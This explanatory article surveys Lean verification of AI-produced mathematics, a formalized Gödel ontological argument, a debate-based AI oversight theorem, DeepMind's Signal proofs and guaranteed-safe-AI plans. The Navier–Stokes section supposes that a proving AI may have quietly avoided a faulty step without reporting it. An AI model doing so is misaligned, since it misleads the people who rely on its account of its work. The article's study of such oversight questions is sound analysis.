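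Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a different objection. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing until forced to. Lean mechanizes the sceptic's part. But mathematicians also come to understand a subject by turning that scepticism on their own mental pictures, and a certificate doesn't do this for them. Friedman says he won't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

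For most people, Friedman is right that accepting a Lean proof means trusting others, because they haven't compiled the code, read the definitions or studied the kernel. But this trust is easier to test than trust in a famous author's reputation. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the proof with a different kernel, and in July 2026 outsiders took three days to trace a false result to the bug behind it. Convincing oneself that a long proof is correct is no safer than relying on a checker, since mathematicians believed Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years. But working through a proof is a better way to learn why the theorem is true, which a kernel's verdict doesn't show.

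## What outside checks of AI-generated proofs have found

When Buzzard wrote his four questions, he had in mind the 722 papers of AI proofs that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. On his Xena blog, he estimates that about 45 percent of them came with Lean code. People outside OpenAI have since examined some of that code and the code for several other AI proofs released in 2026.

### From nine readers to 722 papers

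In May, OpenAI relied on human readers to check its model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The company sent the proof privately to mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 1 August it published ten more results in a 249-page document, with a Lean proof of each. An accompanying file lists twelve formal statements, their locations, and the axioms each one uses. To check that the Lean statements match the claimed results, a reader can therefore look at twelve statements instead of 249 pages. According to the file, only AI agents had reviewed the work by then.

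The October release was much larger. Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI said its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. Buzzard writes that the three papers the company withdrew had a sign error and no Lean code.

All three faulty papers were among the roughly 400 that had no Lean code. This is weak evidence that writing Lean code exposes errors, because if faulty papers were spread at random through the collection, all three would still be in that group about one time in six. The three papers may also have shared a single mistake, in which case they count as one observation.

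### Code that leaves out the main theorem

Buzzard found a more common problem among the results that did have code. For about 38 of 290 such theorems, or 13 percent, the Lean code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. (He is counting theorems, and several papers can belong to one result.) OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

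His example is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how irregular a shape is at a point. For a curve, it is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where the curve crosses itself once. Algebraists describe a shape near a point by a local ring. Lech conjectured that a local ring's multiplicity cannot exceed that of another local ring built over it in a suitable way. In its paper, OpenAI claims to prove this in every dimension and characteristic. But the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Lean has therefore not checked the proof of Lech's conjecture.

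A formal proof can also establish a paper's main result without covering its other claims. On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly, without creases. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, wrote the next day that nobody had run the Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), published the same day, describes a public build in which Lean accepted it, so the build may have finished between the two reports. The formal theorem gives one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but readers still have to rely on the written argument for that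 claim.

Meta's attempt to formalize textbooks went much worse. In spring 2026 the company announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the code. Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and thought the AI had proved exactly what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the code matched the books.

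Test problems for AI provers have similar faults. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, reports that an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks recorded 4,833 findings, including false statements, empty theorems and unreliable axioms. All of this code had passed Lean's checks.

### The written proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that such a flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere. The company says it began the effort on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It released a 166-page written proof along with Lean code. Scientific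 American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

That could refer to any of three claims:

- Lean has proved the formal theorem.
- The formal theorem is the one OpenAI announced.
- The 166-page written proof is correct.

Lean's acceptance supports only the formal theorem, so someone has to compare that theorem with the announced one to confirm that they match. One detail to check is whether the theorem allows an outside force. Under the official wording of the prize problem, a proof of breakdown counts even if a smooth outside force drives the fluid, though a theorem without such a force would be stronger. Bastounis and colleagues describe a companion result on the Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid, as unforced, but they don't say this about the Navier–Stokes result. A later paper that cites OpenAI's manuscript, *Finite-Time Blowup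 for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), also allows a force. The safest reading is therefore that, for some smooth starting flow and possibly a smooth outside force, no smooth solution lasts for all time.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object to treating the code as a check of the written proof. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They illustrate the problem with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Lean accepted that proof even though the written argument was wrong.

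They found two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which solves the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

where F is a given smooth function that repeats in both directions and averages zero. One can break F into waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies k₁ and k₂. Apart from a constant factor, the solution φ comes from dividing the size of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never zero for the waves in F, because √2 is irrational, but it can be small. For the frequencies 29 and −12 it is about 0.012, so dividing by it makes that wave about 80 times as large. In general, the enlargement is at most proportional to the frequency, which is also the effect of taking one derivative.

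The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F. A wave of frequency k then contributes at most a fixed multiple of 1/|k|³, and the sum of these contributions over all pairs of whole numbers is finite, so the published estimate is sound. The Lean proof uses m + 5 derivatives of F and a sum of terms like 1/|k|⁴, which gives a weaker estimate. The weaker estimate is still sufficient because F has derivatives of every order.

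The other mismatch is larger. It isn't enough to construct one solution that blows up, because another solution with the same starting flow might stay smooth. The proof therefore takes two solutions and shows that their difference, w, is zero. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a ball whose size grows with R. The written proof gives the bound

(C/R)[(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

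and the Lean proof gives

C[(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)].

Here C is a constant, B measures the size of w in the ball, and A measures how quickly w changes there. The last terms of the two bounds agree, but the Lean bound also involves A. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but it can't be used to bound A in terms of B, so the published bound doesn't follow from the formal one.

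The arguments behind the two bounds also differ. The written proof cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative so that it needs only an easier case of that theorem, and this extra derivative is the source of A. An AI system whose code must compile has a good reason to do this if the theorem it would otherwise cite is hard to formalize.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in each of these places, and it took a little over three minutes each time. Confirming the differences by hand was slow and delicate. Neither difference shows a mistake in the written proof, but the code can't be used to confirm these steps. The more serious worry is that the AI may have avoided a faulty step elsewhere without reporting it, as the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could also have done. The written proof therefore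 needs referees like any other, even though the theorem doesn't depend on it.

### Whether faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook lists all polynomials in ten variables with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p. It defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers from 0 up. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist and r is undefined.

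They prove that no program can decide for every polynomial whether N exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. More complicated definitions of N give harder problems, without limit. A translator that always returned either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists would have to solve all of them. This is what they mean by saying that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

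The proof is convincing, but it covers less than that phrase suggests. It rules out only a translator that must give a definite answer for every possible text, so one that sometimes answers "I don't know" is still possible. It also doesn't show that any particular paper is too hard to translate. Human translators can't decide all these cases either. A translator can also avoid the question by making "N exists" a named hypothesis, so the reader knows what still needs proof. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the AI was free to prove the theorem in any way that worked, not because of this difficulty.

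The example does show a practical danger. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Every n then has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 (with the other variables set to anything), so N does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If a translator uses that function, Lean sets N to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the identity. Someone who didn't know this convention could easily think Lean had confirmed that N exists.

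### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of the ten results from August led to a public dispute about whether the formal theorem meant what OpenAI thought. Any group can be used to build a group von Neumann algebra, roughly by also allowing its elements to be added, multiplied by complex numbers and combined in infinite limits. Different groups can give the same algebra. For example, the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group when added with carrying, dropping any third digit, and a different group when added without carrying. In the first group 01 + 01 is 10, and in the second it is 00. Both groups give an algebra that amounts to four separate copies of the complex numbers.

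In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that different groups cannot have the same algebra if they have two properties. The first, called ICC, is that every element g other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements xgx⁻¹ for x in the group. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), which roughly means that if the group acts on a space by rotations and barely moves some vector, it must leave some nonzero vector unmoved. OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups with both properties and the same algebra, and proved this in 37,000 lines of Lean.

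The next day J. L. Nielsen, a researcher in topological physics, published a paper rejecting the counterexample. As 梦晨 explains, he argued that one of the groups has neither property. An element that commutes with everything has no conjugate except itself, so a group with such an element besides the identity isn't ICC. Nielsen thought the lemmas in the code applied to a transformed version of the group and might not cover these elements. He wrote two versions of his objection in Lean, which accepted both. His abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, ends with "The conjecture remains open."

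Nielsen suggested three ways in which Lean could have accepted OpenAI's proof anyway. One was that the code proves property (T) for part of a group and then uses that result as if it covered the whole group. The kernel rules this out, because a proof about the part has a different type from a proof about the whole. Another was that the group in the code is not the one in OpenAI's written description. The description would then be wrong, but the group in the code would still refute the conjecture. The third was that the code's definition of property (T) differs from Kazhdan's, and only this would make the counterexample fail.

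Nielsen's own Lean proofs can't settle this. If Lean accepts one proof that a group has a property and another that it does not, then either Lean is inconsistent or the two proofs are about different groups or different properties, so somebody has to compare the definitions. Nielsen also said that he had not confirmed from the code whether a second group in the construction is ICC, and that the code might well prove that it is.

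No specialist seems to have published a direct reply to him, but the work that has appeared supports OpenAI. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (August 2026) gives a counterexample of two groups. It also describes OpenAI's "binary-carry construction" as producing infinitely many ICC groups with property (T) and the same algebra. noze reports that OpenAI's document acknowledges a separate counterexample by Shuoxing Zhou, found partly with GPT-5.6 Sol. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists the conjecture as disproved.

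The conjecture is therefore almost certainly false, even if Nielsen is right about OpenAI's groups, because at least one other counterexample exists. Publishing a comparison of OpenAI's definition of property (T) with the standard one would answer his objection directly, and would take much less work than tracing 37,000 lines of code, as he did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than twenty years of full-time work to read at ten seconds per line.

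The statement is far shorter. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis takes up one line of Lean. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any n in ℕ, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Since ℕ starts at 0 in Lean, −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians have long known that the zeta function is zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the definition also excludes that point. Anyone who knows the hypothesis and a little Lean can check this line, and specialists in both had done so before Alpöge released his proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that he could not have worded the statement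 to suit his proof, because the statement was already in Mathlib.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one. Dozens of people compiled the library and got an identical file containing the raw proof. The checkers worked from that file, which contains no programs, so malicious code in the library could not have interfered with the check.

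In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published a log of his checks on the day of the release. He compiled all 175,187 modules without an error and confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. Without the second check, a change to the definition of the zeta function could have gone unnoticed, because the statement would have looked the same. The kernel nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three.

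The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once he raised the limit.

Claude helped find the proof and also wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. This would be a concern if the result depended on those checks alone, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which both predate con-leche, also accepted the proof. Sutherland's files are public, and anyone can repeat the checks on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

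On 22 November KIberblick noted that nobody had yet understood the proof, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but not why. A month earlier, Bastounis and colleagues had said they thought a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth less than a readable one, since much of the interest lies in methods that could solve other problems. They thought it would be even worse if people accepted a wrong written proof because it had been mistranslated into Lean. That could not happen with the proof as Alpöge released it, because the Lean library was itself the proof and not a translation of a long written argument.

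### Tools for comparing papers with code

Most theorems that AI systems prove are not already stated in Mathlib, so people have to compare the paper with the code. After researchers noticed that some of OpenAI's Lean code did not match its papers, Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich built HumanLean. According to 新智元, the system uses AI to help people check a proof, trace the theorems and assumptions the proof relies on, and find differences between the code and the paper.

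Other tools help authors make the comparison themselves. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes one that links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the assumption it formalizes in the paper, and marks any hypothesis missing from the paper's text. An author can then confirm the statement one assumption at a time without reading the Lean proofs, which for one paper filled 136 files. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes a system that writes papers on causal inference and shows each English statement beside its Lean version. It also labels any hypothesis that the Lean version needs but the paper leaves out, so a reader could discover a hidden assumption like Euclid's. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, another tool for matching papers with code.

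Authors are well placed to judge whether a formal translation matches their paper because they know what they meant. When the PaperFormalizer team ran their system on their own paper about neural causal models, it proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. The team could judge whether those refutations applied to their claims or only to a bad translation. Nobody has that knowledge of a paper written by an AI system, so an outside expert has to decide what the text means. *Paper2Lean* (2026) used expert reviewers for this purpose when its system formalized 20 optimization papers.

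It is unclear whether AI can take over the comparison. GPT-6 Astra found real mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof within minutes, but the AI systems that checked Meta's textbooks approved many bad translations. A person can check any mismatch a tool reports by comparing the two passages, but a report of no mismatches means little unless someone has measured how many the tool misses. The 38 theorems on Buzzard's list would be a good test, because a tool that works should flag every one of them.

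In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain how to have AI write all the code to formalize a self-contained paper of up to about 150 pages. They still advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements themselves.

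## Formal checks of philosophical and safety arguments

Lean proofs in mathematics start from axioms that nearly all mathematicians accept, but arguments about ethics, politics or the safety of a machine start from disputed premises and often use words that nobody has defined exactly. Formalizing such an argument can show whether its premises contradict one another and what else they imply, but it can't show that they are true. In the best-known case, a computer found a contradiction that philosophers had missed for about forty years.

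### Gödel's argument for God

An ontological argument tries to prove by logic alone that God exists. Anselm, Descartes and Leibniz each gave one, and in 1970 Kurt Gödel wrote his own in a short manuscript. He used modal logic, which deals with what is possible and necessary. A statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been.

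Gödel takes the idea of a "positive" property as basic and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. He needs five assumptions:

1. For any property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive. (Gödel gets this from the assumption that any number of positive properties combine into a positive one.)
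4. If a property is positive, it is necessarily positive.
5. Existing necessarily is positive.

The last one depends on two definitions. In Gödel's manuscript, a property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, every possible world contains something with that essence.

Gödel first shows that, for any positive property, something could have it. If nothing could have a positive property F, then nothing could have F without also having its opposite, so F would necessarily imply its opposite. By axiom 2 the opposite would then also be positive, which axiom 1 forbids. Being God-like is a positive property by axiom 3, so there could be a God-like being.

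In a possible world that contains such a being, all the being's properties are positive, because if one were not, its opposite would be, and the being would have both. By axiom 4, these properties are positive in every world, so anything God-like in any world has them all. Being God-like is therefore an essence of this being. By axiom 5, the being exists necessarily, so every world, including ours, contains a God-like being.

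### The contradiction

In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013), Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized this argument on a computer. They translated modal logic into ordinary logic by treating each sentence as a statement about worlds. For example, "necessarily q" becomes "q is true in every world that is possible from this one". General-purpose provers could then search for proofs.

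The logician Dana Scott had made a small change to the argument when he copied it out. With Scott's change, the provers confirmed that the conclusion follows. But when one of them, Leo-II, received the unedited axioms, it derived a contradiction from them, as *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote in 2016 that it had taken them a long time to understand the program's derivation, but the idea behind it is simple:

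1. Nothing could be different from itself. So being different from itself necessarily implies every property, because there can be no exception.
2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is therefore an essence of everything.
3. A thing exists necessarily only if every world contains something with each of its essences. No world contains anything different from itself, so nothing could exist necessarily.
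4. By axiom 5, necessary existence is positive, and something could have any positive property. This contradicts step 3.

Scott added the requirement that a thing have its own essences, which rules out step 2. Gödel had overlooked a degenerate case, as mathematicians often do in ordinary proofs. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) mentions a recent study by Benzmüller and Scott that removes the contradiction in two ways, one of them new.

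The contradiction uses only axioms 1, 2 and 5, so these three can't all be true with Gödel's definitions. The probabilities a reader gives to each being false must therefore add up to at least 100 percent, which means at least one axiom should get a third or more. A reader who judged the axioms one at a time could think each was 90 percent likely to be true and not notice the conflict.

The conclusion of a valid argument can be doubtful even if its premises are consistent. If the argument has five premises, each 90 percent likely, its conclusion might be only 50 percent likely, because each premise could be false in a different tenth of the cases.

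### What Scott's version implies

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that everything true is necessarily true and nothing could have happened differently, which few people would accept. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Vienna. Being God-like necessarily implies every property of that being, and every possible world contains a God-like being, so it is raining in Vienna in every possible world. The same reasoning works for any true statement. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out this "modal collapse" in 1987, and the provers confirmed it. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting later proposed versions that avoid it.

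Formalizing also shows which assumptions an argument needs. Philosophers usually discuss this argument in a strong modal logic called S5. Benzmüller uses Lean's command for listing axioms to confirm that both Scott's conclusion and the modal collapse need only one assumption about possible worlds: if a second world is possible from a first, the first is possible from the second. Rejecting the rest of S5 therefore does not refute the argument.

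Computers can do much of this logical work quickly. Benzmüller turned the steps of the arguments he had studied with Scott into 294 theorems. Together, six automated provers proved 227 of them within ten seconds each. None proved any of 45 further statements, which the original study had refuted or left open.

But none of this settles what "positive" means. Suppose there is only one possible world, and call a property positive if a certain chair has it. All five of Scott's axioms are then true, and the chair is God-like. This model shows that the axioms are consistent, just as Hilbert's models did for geometry. Anyone who wants the conclusion to be about God has to give "positive" a meaning that excludes the chair and persuade people that the axioms are true with that meaning, which a proof assistant can't help them do.

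### A theorem about AI debate

One proposal for how people could judge AI systems that know more than they do is to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proves a theorem about such debates, and Irving formalized the theorem in Lean.

Suppose people could answer a hard question by making a long series of small judgments, each of which may depend on earlier ones. People don't always give the same answer, so each judgment has some probability of being "yes". People would take too long to make all the judgments, so two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, carry out most of the process for them.

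At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes". If Bob accepts her number, a random draw with that probability decides the answer, and they move to the next step. If Bob challenges it, the judge puts that question to people repeatedly. Alice wins if her number was close enough, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never challenges, the last answer decides the outcome.

The theorem has two parts. If the full process would answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, an honest Alice gets a "yes" with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If it would answer "yes" at most a third of the time, an honest Bob gets a "no" with probability at least 3/5, whatever Alice does. In the discussion of *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), Irving told Buzzard that these probabilities only need to be above 1/2. Holding 101 debates and taking the majority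 result would raise a probability of 3/5 to about 98 percent.

The judge's workload depends on how sensitive the process is to small errors. If changing every probability by at most ε changes the final probability by at most kε, the judge has to detect errors of roughly 1/k, which takes a number of answers proportional to k². This number doesn't grow with the length of the process unless k does, but k may be as large as T in a process where an error at any of T steps can change the result. The judge would then need more answers than the full process would take, so debate saves human effort only when the process is fairly stable.

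The theorem doesn't require human answers to be right. In the Lean code, human judgment is a function that assigns each question a fixed probability, and the "correct" result is whatever the full process would usually conclude. If most people would misjudge a step, an honest Alice has to report the probability of their mistaken answer, and more debates only make the mistaken conclusion more certain.

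A fixed probability also means that a person's answer can't depend on who asks, how they word the question or what the debaters have said before. The persuasion experiments give good reason to doubt that people answer this way. Even if they do, the theorem shows only that honest strategies exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will produce AI systems that use them. Irving called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

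### What DeepMind proved about Signal

Claims about software are easier to formalize, because a program already has an exact form. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines describe what "secure" means and what each instruction does on a common type of processor. Anyone checking the claim can therefore concentrate on the trusted lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof.

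The agents proved that past messages stay secret if someone steals the keys later, and that a conversation becomes secure again after a temporary break-in, under certain conditions. They also proved that messages are authentic. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification.

The team also restored two old bugs in test copies of the code. One caused the program to save an unsafe session, and the other broke a check on a public key (Antipov, 2026, *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*). In both cases the agents proved that the code was insecure. This is evidence that the specifications weren't so weak that any program would satisfy them, though two bugs are a small test.

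Antipov also reports that the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, the part of the protocol that keeps changing the keys. None of these was a fault in Signal's current code.

Some news coverage claimed more than the proofs show. 9to5Mac wrote in a headline that the analysis "proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure", but WhatsApp runs its own software, which the team did not examine. The proofs don't cover all of Signal either. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the researchers checked a small test program linked with libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that the proofs exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and leaks through timing or power use, and that they assume the underlying encryption methods are sound.

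Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, argues that the result does not mean "zero bugs". A program can crash or waste memory without breaking any of the security properties the team specified. An attacker can also bypass the encryption. Antipov mentions a known way of linking a stranger's device to a protected chat.

The trusted lines can also be wrong. The security firm Symbolic Software (2026) says it found three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, another cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification, and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. This is one side's account in a dispute with libcrux's developers, but others can check each claim against the code.

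### Whether proofs could guarantee safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification in that model, or that the probability of breaking it is below some limit.

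They argue that a proof covers every situation in the model, while testing covers only those someone thought to try. A powerful AI system could write the proof, since a simple program can check it. The Signal project is good evidence for this part of the plan, and it weakens the objection that such proofs would cost too much, at least for software of that size. Max Tegmark, one of the plan's co-authors, is involved in a separate attempt to verify Signal. Lean FRO (2026) describes it as a joint effort with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation.

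Critics think the world model is the weak point of formal safety proofs. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about a model gives no strong guarantee about the physical world unless the model is accurate. He thinks the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately enough.

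Engineers might be able to prove that the software in a machine that makes DNA to order never lets it make a sequence from a fixed list of dangerous ones. To prove that the machine never makes anything that could start a pandemic, they would need a model of what every possible sequence does in living bodies and populations, and nobody has one. By contrast, the Signal team could use a description of what each processor instruction does, though even that left out timing and power use.

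A simple inequality shows how much the model matters:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

If a proof limits the first term to one in a million but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, the limit on the total is still about 1 percent, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

Supporters of the plan accept that no model will be perfect, and some have tried to build that uncertainty into the guarantee. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider many hypotheses about the world, weighted by the evidence, and look for a cautious one that is still plausible. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm under the first, 1 percent under the second and 50 percent under the third. The average risk is about 0.7 percent,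 but if the third hypothesis counts as plausible, a cautious system would treat the risk as 50 percent and refuse to act.

This protects people from relying too heavily on one favoured model, but the mathematical guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the system considers. If an action could cause harm in a way that none of those hypotheses describes, the calculated limit may be far too low. Dalrymple has also proposed monitoring an AI system while it runs and switching to a safe backup when events don't match the model. This works only if the mismatch shows up before serious harm is done and a safe backup exists. Both conditions are plausible for a factory machine, which can often just stop, but much less plausible for an AI system that advises a government, because people may act on its advice before anyone notices that the model was wrong.
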